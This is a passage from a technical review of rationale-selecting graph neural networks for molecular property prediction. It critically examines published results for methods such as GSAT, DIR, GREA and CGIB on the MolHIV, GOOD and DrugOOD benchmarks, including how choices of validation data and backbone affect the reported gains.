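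### Adding a simple rule

Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a dual-channel network. One channel is an ordinary rationale network. The other adds up all the nodes' feature vectors and applies a linear model to the total, which amounts to a rule about counts, such as "at least as many red nodes as blue". A small logic-based network combines the two outputs and learns how much weight to give each. The channels train separately for 20 epochs and then together. During training, the method pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1 so that the combining network can't get extra information from their exact values.

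The preprint tests this on three synthetic datasets, with ten runs each. The network used only the rule channel when the label depended on whether red or blue nodes were more common, and only the subgraph channel when it depended on a motif. On the third dataset, where a positive graph needs both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both channels. It reached 100 per cent accuracy there, compared with 95 for SMGNN alone, and fell to about 50 when either channel was switched off. The learned rule required at least 1.23 red nodes on average, which means two whole nodes.

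The gains on real data were small. The table gives the F1 score for AIDS (compounds labelled by activity against HIV), the AUC for BBBP and accuracy for the others.

| Data | GIN | GSAT | GSAT with rule | SMGNN | SMGNN with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Mutagenicity | 81 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 80 |
| BBBP | 68 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 87 |
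| Digits | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 93 |

On the AIDS dataset, Azzolin and colleagues added a constant feature so that the rule channel could count atoms, and the networks learned to classify molecules by whether they had more than about 13. With strong size penalties, these networks scored 99, compared with 68 to 70 for the rationale networks alone. The averages leave out the one or two runs in ten that did not choose the rule. A size cut-off that works this well probably reflects how researchers assembled the dataset more than it reflects HIV. A user can see the cut-off in the rule, but the highlighted subgraphs did not reveal it.

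Whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier depends heavily on lipophilicity and polarity, so a rule about atom counts should help predict it. On BBBP, however, the networks with GSAT and SMGNN relied on the subgraph channel in nine runs out of ten. This doesn't show that a single group determines the property, because a graph network can also count atoms, particularly if its mask lets most of the molecule through.

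### Rationales for numerical properties

Regression replaces the label with a number, such as a melting point. GREA, the method that combines each rationale with other graphs' complements, handles it by replacing the cross-entropy with the squared error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, train the selector on

error(rationale) + α × error(rationale + other complements) + β × | average node weight − γ |

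where γ is the desired share of nodes in the rationale. They tested it on four properties of polymers, materials made of repeating units, with random splits into training and test data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the property that the predictions account for, with a GCN backbone.

| Method | Glass transition temperature | Melting temperature | Density | Oxygen permeability |
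|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GREA without swaps | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Best competing method | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| GREA | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

GREA has the best average on all four, but on most of them its lead over the next-best method is within the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include a plain GCN with ordinary training, so it can't show whether selecting a rationale helps.

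The swaps also give wrong training targets when a property is the sum of contributions from the rationale and the complement. Suppose the rationale contributes 2 and the complement −1, for a total of 1. Swapping in a complement that contributes −3 would change the total to −1, but GREA still trains the network to predict 1. The swaps nevertheless raised the R² for permeability from 0.46 to 0.94. That dataset has only 595 polymers, so the swaps may have worked mainly by adding variety to a small training set.

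Like the 2020 graph bottleneck, GREA computes its node vectors on the complete graph, so information about the whole polymer can reach the rationale. This would help to explain why GREA's accuracy hardly depended on γ over a wide range. Liu and colleagues treat the full context as an advantage, since DIR loses it when it cuts out edges. The full context may well improve accuracy, but it weakens the claim that the highlighted nodes are the reason for the prediction.

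An earlier result points to the same limit. The fragments selected by the 2020 graph bottleneck preserved predicted activity at the dopamine receptor much better than they preserved QED, a drug-likeness score. QED combines whole-molecule quantities such as weight, lipophilicity and the number of hydrogen-bond donors, so it's not surprising that a fragment preserves it less well.

### Pairs of molecules

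Some properties belong to two molecules at once. The C–CF₃ group that makes a molecule less soluble in water may matter little in oil, so the right rationale depends on the solvent. Lee and colleagues condition the information bottleneck on the second molecule:

maximise I(rationale; label | solvent) − β I(rationale; solute | solvent)

Each term measures information beyond what the solvent already provides. Their method, CGIB, rewrites the second term as

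I(rationale; solute | solvent) = I(rationale; solute and solvent) − I(rationale; solvent)

It first adds information about the solvent's atoms to each solute atom's vector. It then limits the first quantity on the right by replacing atom vectors with noise, as VGIB does, and raises the second by training the rationale to predict the solvent. A variant uses a contrastive loss for this step. The full loss also includes the error of a prediction made without selecting a subgraph.

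The table compares CGIB with CIGIN, the network it builds on. The first four datasets cover solvation free energy, the energy change when a molecule dissolves, and the last two cover the wavelengths that coloured molecules absorb and emit. Errors are root mean squared, so lower is better. The last column gives the β that Lee and colleagues chose for CGIB.

| Data | CIGIN | CGIB | CGIB, contrastive | β for CGIB |
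|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 0.905 | 0.831 | 0.852 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CompSol | 0.308 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Abraham | 0.411 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 10⁻⁶ |
| MNSol | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.538 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Absorption | 19.32 | 17.87 | 18.11 | 10⁻³ |
| Emission | 25.09 | 24.44 | 23.90 | 10⁻¹ |

CGIB lowers the error by 3 to 10 per cent on these datasets, but conditioning on the solvent can't explain all of this, because FreeSolv has only one solvent, water, and CGIB still lowers the error there by 8 per cent. The chosen values of β are tiny for most of the solvation data. At β = 10⁻¹⁰, the penalty has practically no influence, so little pushes the selector to leave out atoms. This fits the view that solvation energy depends on the whole molecule, and suggests that some of the gain comes from the architecture or the additional loss terms.

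Lee and colleagues also predicted whether two drugs interact. The AUC rose from 93.3 to 94.7 on one dataset and from 98.5 to 98.8 on another. On pairs that included a drug missing from the training data, it rose from 74.0 to 74.6 and from 79.2 to 81.1.

### Do the rationales agree with known chemistry?

Both teams compared only a few of their rationales with published chemistry. Liu and colleagues discuss three polymers from the oxygen permeability data. In one of them, GREA selected non-aromatic rings and methyl groups, which the literature associates with higher permeability because they keep the polymer chains from packing tightly. DIR selected double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms, which the literature associates with lower permeability, and overestimated the permeability of all three polymers.

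Lee and colleagues examined a dye molecule in five solvents. In non-polar benzene, CGIB highlighted a nitrogen–carbon part of low polarity. In the polar solvents ethanol and tetrahydrofuran, it highlighted a more polar oxygen–carbon part. This fits the rule that like dissolves like. CGIB also highlighted the oxygen–carbon part in 1-hexanol and 1-butanol, which Lee and colleagues class as non-polar overall. They attribute this to the solvents' OH groups, which is plausible, but an after-the-fact explanation could also have fit the opposite result. The rationales also changed with β. At β = 1 the model concentrated on the aromatic ring, and at β = 0.01 it concentrated on parts more closely related to reactions.

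These comparisons are weak evidence that the networks learned the right chemistry, because they are the developers' own readings of selected pictures and neither paper describes a blind rating by outside chemists. Azzolin and colleagues cite the 2024 discovery of a structural class of antibiotics by Felix Wong and colleagues as one practical use of motif-based prediction. Wong's team went much further by testing the predicted compounds in the laboratory. However, they found their explanations by searching for the fragments behind a trained network's predictions, so their work supports post-hoc explanation, not networks with a built-in selector.

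## Do rationale networks predict better on unfamiliar molecules?

On most benchmarks, rationale networks predict about as well as ordinary networks with the same backbone. Their clearest gain on real molecules comes from a benchmark whose developers built a shortcut into the training data. Developers recommend rationale networks partly for a practical reason: if one functional group determines a property, a network that predicts from that group alone should cope well with a new carbon skeleton. This matters to chemists, who mostly want predictions for molecules that nobody has measured.

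### How benchmarks make molecules unfamiliar

Chemists tend to make compounds in series that share a skeleton. A random split therefore puts close relatives of the test molecules into the training set, which makes the test too easy. Benchmarks avoid this by sorting the molecules into groups and keeping whole groups out of training.

A scaffold split groups molecules by their Bemis–Murcko scaffold, the rings and the chains that connect them, without the side chains. Toluene, phenol and aspirin all have benzene as their scaffold, so all three end up in the same set. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a standard collection of graph datasets, splits its molecular data this way. Its MolHIV dataset has 32,901 molecules for training and 4,113 each for validation and testing. Molecules average about 25 atoms in both the training and test sets, so MolHIV tests models on new scaffolds without much change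 in molecule size.

A size split groups molecules by their number of atoms. Developers usually train on the large molecules and test on the small ones.

*DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark in which a network predicts whether a compound is active. Its data come from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements that curators extract from journal articles, and it has assay, scaffold and size splits. The assay split groups molecules by the laboratory experiment that measured them. For the data on IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves its target's activity, this split has 34,179 training molecules from the 311 largest assays. The test set has 19,032 molecules from 699 small assays, according to *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

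Rationale methods are poorly suited to the assay split. The network receives only the molecule, but the label also depends on the protein used in the assay, so the same molecule can be labelled active in one assay and inactive in another. GSAT's theorem and DIR's causal diagram both assume that some part of the molecule determines the label, which is false for such molecules.

### New molecules or a changed shortcut

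A method that helps a model predict on new kinds of molecules may not help when a shortcut learned in training stops working, and vice versa. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests the two problems separately. It has three molecular datasets, each with scaffold and size splits. GOOD-HIV has the same task as MolHIV. GOOD-PCBA has 128 yes-or-no tests of biological activity, in which only 1.4 per cent of the labels are positive. In GOOD-ZINC, the model predicts a computed solubility score.

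Under *covariate shift*, the test set contains new kinds of molecule. Gui and colleagues sorted the molecules by scaffold or size and cut the sorted list into training, validation and test sets. In the size split of GOOD-HIV, the training molecules have 17 to 222 atoms, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), so the smaller molecules are in the validation and test sets.

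Under *concept shift*, the link between the scaffold (or size) and the label changes between training and testing. Gui and colleagues created this shift by choosing which molecules went into each set. Suppose 100 molecules share a scaffold and half of them are active. Each active molecule goes into the training set with probability 0.9 and each inactive one with probability 0.1, so the training set gets about 45 active and 5 inactive molecules. The test set gets the rest, about 5 active and 45 inactive. Every molecule keeps its measured label, but the scaffold is associated with activity in training and with inactivity in testing. A network that relies on the scaffold will therefore do worse than guessing on the test set.

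| Benchmark | Split by | What changes in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| OGB, including MolHIV | Scaffold | New scaffolds |
| GOOD, covariate shift | Scaffold or size | New scaffolds or sizes |
| GOOD, concept shift | Scaffold or size | The link between scaffold or size and the label |
| DrugOOD | Assay, scaffold or size | New assays, scaffolds or sizes |

Only the concept splits in GOOD deliberately change a shortcut between training and test data, which is the problem that DIR and the other causal methods are designed to solve. In theory, a good rationale should also help with new scaffolds, because the predictor would receive only the familiar functional group.

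GOOD is built on the assumption that scaffold and size do not determine the label. Gui and colleagues concede that causal features may be hard to separate strictly from the others in practice. The assumption can fail badly, as it does for the HIV drug nevirapine. Rings contain 18 of its 20 non-hydrogen atoms, so its scaffold is nearly the whole drug. A network that learned to ignore scaffolds would ignore most of the molecule.

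### The first claims on MolHIV

Wu and colleagues reported a prediction AUC of 77.05 for DIR on MolHIV, compared with 76.20 for ordinary training. The GSAT and GMT teams later tested several methods on the same data. The table gives average AUCs with the spread over runs, and the second column shows which team ran each experiment. The GSAT* version starts from a pretrained network, and the GMT-sam version averages over sampled subgraphs.

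| Method | Tested by developers of | Backbone | Ordinary training | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | DIR | GIN, virtual node | 76.20 ± 1.14 | 77.05 ± 0.57 | +0.85 |
| DIR | GSAT | GIN | 76.69 ± 1.25 | 76.34 ± 1.01 | −0.35 |
| IB-subgraph | GSAT | GIN | 76.69 ± 1.25 | 76.43 ± 2.65 | −0.26 |
| GSAT | GSAT | GIN | 76.69 ± 1.25 | 76.47 ± 1.53 | −0.22 |
| GSAT | GMT | GIN | 76.69 ± 1.25 | 76.12 ± 0.91 | −0.57 |
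| GMT-sam | GMT | GIN | 76.69 ± 1.25 | 77.22 ± 0.93 | +0.53 |
| GSAT | GSAT | PNA | 78.91 ± 1.04 | 80.24 ± 0.73 | +1.33 |
| GSAT* | GSAT | PNA | 78.91 ± 1.04 | 80.67 ± 0.95 | +1.76 |
| GSAT | GMT | PNA | 78.91 ± 1.04 | 79.82 ± 0.67 | +0.91 |
| GMT-sam | GMT | PNA | 78.91 ± 1.04 | 80.58 ± 0.83 | +1.67 |

With GIN, every difference, including DIR's original gain, is smaller than the spread of the plain network's score. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment at least five times. They call their spreads standard errors, which would make the gain of 0.85 smaller than its uncertainty of 1.27. If the spreads are instead standard deviations over five runs, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors, which is still weak evidence. Miao and colleagues tuned DIR extensively but could not match the published scores, which they attribute to the different backbone.

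DIR's result on MolHIV is also hard to attribute to the rationale, because Wu and colleagues kept 80 per cent of the molecule's edges in it. Without the variance term, DIR scored 76.05, slightly below ordinary training, so swapping complements did not help by itself.

A further measurement is only weak evidence that the discarded 20 per cent contained a shortcut. On MolHIV, the classifier that predicts the label from the discarded part had a confidence score of 0.187, where 0.693 is an even guess and lower scores mean more confidence. But only about 3.5 per cent of the molecules in MolHIV are active, so a classifier that ignored the molecule and always output this rate would score about 0.15. The classifier may therefore have learned only that most molecules are inactive.

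The gains with PNA are more convincing. Miao and colleagues ran each network ten times, and GSAT's gain of 1.33 points is about three times its standard error. When Chen and colleagues reran GSAT for their paper on GMT, the gain was 0.91 points. Both papers report the same plain PNA score to the second decimal place, so Chen and colleagues probably copied it, and both gains would then depend on the same ten baseline runs.

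The baseline was also a reduced version of PNA. Miao and colleagues removed the part that scales an atom's messages according to its number of neighbours, because it acts as a kind of attention and might conflict with GSAT. This may have reduced the plain network's accuracy, but we can't tell by how much from the published scores. Moving from plain GIN to plain PNA raised the AUC by 2.2 points, more than any rationale method in the table added, so the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of method.

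The spread over runs also leaves out the error from the choice of test molecules, because every run uses the same 4,113. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, only about 140 of them are active, so this choice alone gives an AUC near 77 a standard error of more than 2 points. Some of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same molecules, but a lead of 1 point on this test set could still disappear on another.

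### The smaller OGB datasets

Miao and colleagues also compared GSAT with plain PNA on five smaller datasets. BACE covers inhibitors of an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, and BBBP records whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier. ClinTox records whether drugs failed clinical trials because of toxicity, Tox21 has results from 12 toxicity tests, and SIDER lists the side effects of marketed drugs.

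| Test AUC | BACE | BBBP | ClinTox | Tox21 | SIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 0.6 | 56.5 ± 1.9 |
| GSAT | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 87.8 ± 2.4 | 75.0 ± 0.7 | 57.6 ± 1.2 |
| GSAT* | 73.6 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 1.7 | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 1.0 |

GSAT or GSAT* scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, more than chance would suggest. But the better version varies by dataset. GSAT gained 3.9 points on BACE, where GSAT* gained almost nothing, while GSAT* gained 2.7 points on SIDER, where GSAT gained 1.1. A developer has to choose a version before seeing the test scores, so the best score in each column overstates what to expect. GSAT* also receives more training than the plain PNA, because it starts from a trained network and continues training it.

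The gain on BBBP did not appear in the dual-channel experiments of Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, where GSAT scored 2 points below plain GIN. BBBP is also small, so a test set containing a tenth of its molecules would have only about 200.

### Twelve splits in GOOD

GOOD gives a more controlled comparison because every method gets the same backbone and training settings. Gui and colleagues used GIN with a virtual node, an artificial node that exchanges messages with every atom. The network had three layers for HIV and ZINC and five for PCBA. They ran most experiments ten times. For each special method they tuned one or two settings, such as the share of edges that DIR keeps, and tried three to eight values on every split.

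They compared DIR with ordinary training and with several methods that select no subgraph. Five of these, including IRM and V-REx, the two shown in the table below, use the environment labels that GOOD provides. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, much as DIR's variance term does, but its environments are real groups of molecules instead of swapped complements.

The table gives test scores for the network that did best on a validation set with its own distribution shift. "New" marks covariate shift and "changed link" marks concept shift. HIV scores are AUCs. PCBA scores are average precision, which would be about 1.4 for a random ranking. ZINC scores are average errors, so lower is better.

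| Dataset and split | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.6 ± 2.0 | 68.0 ± 2.5 | 70.8 ± 1.4 | 67.5 ± 2.6 |
| HIV, new sizes | 59.9 ± 2.9 | 59.0 ± 2.7 | 58.5 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 1.4 |
| HIV, changed link to scaffold | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 72.6 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.8 | 69.1 ± 0.9 |
| HIV, changed link to size | 63.3 ± 2.5 | 59.9 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 2.0 |
| PCBA, new scaffolds | 16.9 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 0.4 | 17.0 ± 0.3 | 15.0 ± 0.3 |
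| PCBA, new sizes | 17.9 ± 0.4 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 17.8 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.2 |
| PCBA, changed link to scaffold | 21.6 ± 1.0 | 21.2 ± 0.4 | 22.0 ± 0.9 | 22.2 ± 0.4 |
| PCBA, changed link to size | 15.4 ± 0.5 | 16.1 ± 0.5 | 15.6 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 0.3 |
| ZINC, new scaffolds | 0.200 ± 0.011 | 0.203 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.012 | 0.649 ± 0.072 |
| ZINC, new sizes | 0.243 ± 0.007 | 0.240 ± 0.011 | 0.238 ± 0.010 | 0.548 ± 0.028 |
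| ZINC, changed link to scaffold | 0.131 ± 0.004 | 0.131 ± 0.004 | 0.127 ± 0.004 | 0.387 ± 0.104 |
| ZINC, changed link to size | 0.140 ± 0.007 | 0.137 ± 0.012 | 0.142 ± 0.009 | 0.287 ± 0.096 |

DIR beat ordinary training on three of the twelve splits, all with a changed shortcut. It did worse on all six splits with new kinds of molecule. Gui and colleagues explain that DIR recombines rationales and complements it already has, so it never creates a new kind of scaffold or size. The methods that use environment labels stayed close to ordinary training on almost every split.

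On ZINC, DIR's error was between 2 and 3.3 times as large as that of ordinary training. Distribution shift can't be the reason, because DIR also did worse on a random split, with an error of 0.66 against 0.12. More likely, DIR's swaps give wrong training targets for a property that sums over the whole molecule, as solubility roughly does. Gui and colleagues say only that regression needs a more delicate learning process.

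### Where DIR's gain is large

DIR's 9-point lead on the version of HIV where the link between size and label changes is far larger than the variation between runs. The scores on familiar test molecules help to explain it. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 88.1 on molecules like those in the training set, compared with 80.9 when Gui and colleagues split the data at random, so the network gained about 7 points from the planted link between size and label. DIR scored 79.2 on the familiar molecules and 79.4 on the random split, so it apparently made little use of the shortcut.

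The reason is less clear. The rationale still reveals the molecule's size, because DIR keeps a fixed share of the bonds, so larger molecules have larger rationales. The reweighting seems a more likely explanation. The complement's size also predicts the label in training, so the complement classifier can learn this link, and molecules that contradict it then count for more in the main loss. If so, the gain comes more from reweighting the training examples than from finding the right atoms. Gui and colleagues did not test the parts of DIR separately, so this remains a guess.

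The gain does not extend to scaffolds. DIR was 3 points worse than ordinary training on HIV when the link between scaffold and label changed. That experiment used the same design and the same molecules as the one that showed the gain. On GOOD's synthetic motif graphs, where each motif is paired with one base in 95 to 99 per cent of the training graphs, DIR scored 72.1 and ordinary training scored 81.4.

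DIR is also less accurate when the test molecules come from the same distribution as the training molecules. On random splits, it scored 79.4 on HIV and 30.5 on PCBA, compared with 80.9 and 33.8 for ordinary training. It would be worth using only if a chemist expected a model to rely heavily on molecule size as a shortcut.

### DrugOOD and the strength of plain GIN

Ji and colleagues found ordinary training hard to beat on drug data, though they tested no rationale networks. They compared ordinary training with methods that treat assays, scaffolds or molecule sizes as environments. Deep Coral makes the features from different environments vary in the same way, Group DRO lowers the loss in the worst environment, and DANN trains the network so that a second network can't identify the environment from its features. The table gives AUCs on the IC50 data, averaged over three runs.

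| Split | Ordinary training, familiar molecules | Ordinary training, unfamiliar molecules | Deep Coral | Group DRO | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 89.6 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| Scaffold | 87.2 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| Size | 92.4 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 63.5 |

Ordinary training lost 18 to 25 points on unfamiliar molecules but still did better than all three alternatives on every split. IRM did no better, scoring 69.2 on the assay split and 57.0 on the size split. These methods had trouble fitting even the training data. On the size split, IRM reached only 66.4 on validation molecules like those in training, where ordinary training reached 92.9. Ji and colleagues point out that the methods are designed for environments with a decent number of examples each, while drug data often have few. The scaffold split has 6,881 training scaffolds with about three molecules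 each.

The scaffold split also shows that a new scaffold need not be difficult. Its "familiar" test set has 30,708 molecules on 24,112 scaffolds, far more than the training set has. At least 17,000 of these scaffolds must therefore be new to the network, yet plain GIN scored 87.2 on this set. GIN's lower score of 69.5 on the official unfamiliar set must have other causes as well, such as differences in size or in the mix of assays.

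### Newer methods on molecular data

The methods that followed DIR and GSAT either infer the environments or need labels for them. MoleOOD infers environments from the molecules and looks for substructures whose link to the label holds in all of them. LECI uses the environment labels that benchmarks such as GOOD provide. It trains the model so that the selected subgraph carries no information about the environment and the rest of the molecule carries none about the label. iMoLD, introduced in *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023), first encodes the whole molecule, then replaces the atom vectors with entries from a learned list and separates the stable features from the rest. Like the 2020 graph bottleneck, it therefore works with atom vectors that already contain information about the atoms' surroundings.

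iMoLD's molecular tests use 18 splits, 12 from GOOD and 6 from DrugOOD. In six of the GOOD splits, the link between the label and scaffold or size changes between training and test. The other 12 splits, two-thirds of the total, contain no planted shortcut and only introduce new kinds of molecule.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues report that LECI, the best rationale network on LBAPcore, reached an AUC of 71, little more than 1 point above plain GIN. LBAPcore is named after DrugOOD's ligand-based affinity prediction task and its cleanest data. Ji and colleagues had already reached 72.0 with plain GIN on the assay split of the IC50 data, after trying five learning rates and five batch sizes. If LBAPcore uses the same split, a well-tuned plain GIN scored higher than LECI.

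Developers report larger gains for their own methods, such as GALA's lead of up to 3.8 points over ordinary training. That gain would be useful, but GALA has extra settings to tune and depends on its assistant network having learned the shortcut.

### The choice of validation data

Developers keep the version of a network that had the best validation score during training. GOOD provides two validation sets, one that resembles the training data and one with a shift similar to the test set's. Gui and colleagues reported test scores for networks chosen with each set, which makes it easy to separate the effect of the validation data from the effect of the method. The table shows average AUCs on GOOD-HIV.

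| Split | Ordinary training, familiar validation | Ordinary training, shifted validation | DIR, familiar validation | DIR, shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffolds | 68.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| New sizes | 58.4 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Changed link to scaffold | 65.3 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Changed link to size | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 72.6 |

When the link to size changes, ordinary training scores 44.8 with the familiar validation set, which is worse than guessing, and 63.3 with the shifted one. This 18.5-point difference comes entirely from keeping a different version of the same network, and it cuts DIR's lead from about 24 points to 9. When the link to scaffold changes, using the shifted validation set raises ordinary training's score by 7 points, while Group DRO, the best special method in the comparison, beats ordinary training by only 1.3.

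Comparing methods on the familiar validation set therefore overstates the benefit of those that resist shortcuts, while using the shifted set is realistic only if the developer knows what will change. A chemist can prepare for new scaffolds by holding out some scaffolds or sizes from the available data and validating on them. Preparing for a changed shortcut would require molecules in which the shortcut already fails, and a chemist who had those could also train on them.

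MolHIV falls between these cases. Wu and colleagues describe its validation set as in-distribution, but OGB's official split gives the validation molecules their own scaffolds. MolHIV scores therefore depend partly on choosing a good stopping point on new scaffolds, which every method in the earlier table could do.

### Tuning, noise and extra data

Tuning effort also affects the comparisons, although in GOOD it should favour the special methods. Gui and colleagues tuned each of them on every split and kept the shared settings for ordinary training, yet most of them scored about the same as ordinary training. The benchmark also compares many methods, and the best of several nearly equal methods will usually beat the baseline by some margin through luck. For instance, V-REx led by 1.2 points on HIV with new scaffolds, but scores there varied by 1.4 to 2 points between runs.

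Random edge deletion could explain GSAT's gain with PNA just as well as the rationale does. The network trains on a slightly different graph each time, which tends to reduce overfitting even if the selector picks the wrong atoms. PNA is the larger of the two networks in the GSAT experiments, so it also has more to gain from this noise. Training a plain PNA with edges deleted at random, at a uniform rate, would separate the two explanations.

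Swapped complements may also help as extra training data. They greatly improved GREA's predictions of oxygen permeability on a small set of polymers with random splits, where there was no distribution shift. But mixing graphs is not enough by itself. Gui and colleagues also tested Mixup, which blends the vectors and labels of two graphs, and found that it failed on graph-level tasks, including all three molecular datasets.

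More data can help as much as a better method. Ji and colleagues repeated their experiments with a larger and noisier version of the IC50 data. On the assay split, the AUC of plain GIN on unfamiliar molecules rose from 72.0 to 72.7, about as much as rationale methods gain on DrugOOD data. However, the larger set also changes the test molecules.

### The case for the defence

Miao and colleagues argue that on most real datasets GSAT provides explanations without harming prediction, and that it should predict clearly better only when the training data contain shortcuts. The MolHIV results support the first claim, since GSAT was within 0.6 points of plain GIN in both papers and ahead of plain PNA. GSAT is a reasonable choice for a chemist who wants rationales and would accept equal accuracy.

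Chen and colleagues argue that faithful explanation and good generalisation are closely linked, and that earlier networks generalised poorly because they approximated the average over subgraphs badly. On MolHIV, GMT-sam beat their own run of GSAT by 1.1 points with GIN and 0.8 with PNA. But it beat plain GIN by only 0.5 points, and MolHIV has no annotated rationales with which to check whether better explanations produced the gain.

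Defenders can also object that most molecular benchmarks are the wrong test, because a method that removes shortcuts can't show a benefit when the test set merely contains new molecules. Gui and colleagues make the related point that nobody can expect a model to solve an unknown shift, and they recommend giving the network environment labels that indicate which kind of change to expect. DIR's results on HIV and PCBA with size as a planted shortcut support this defence. On PCBA the gain was 1.5 points on a base of 15.4, about a tenth, and was well outside the variation between runs.

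This defence narrows the original promise, though. A chemist with a new scaffold usually doesn't know whether the old data contain a shortcut or which feature it involves. The feature matters, because DIR helped when the shortcut was size and hurt when it was the scaffold of an HIV inhibitor. The GOOD comparison also includes only one method that selects a rationale, and that method produced unstable rationales even on simple data, so its failures don't show how a better selector would do.
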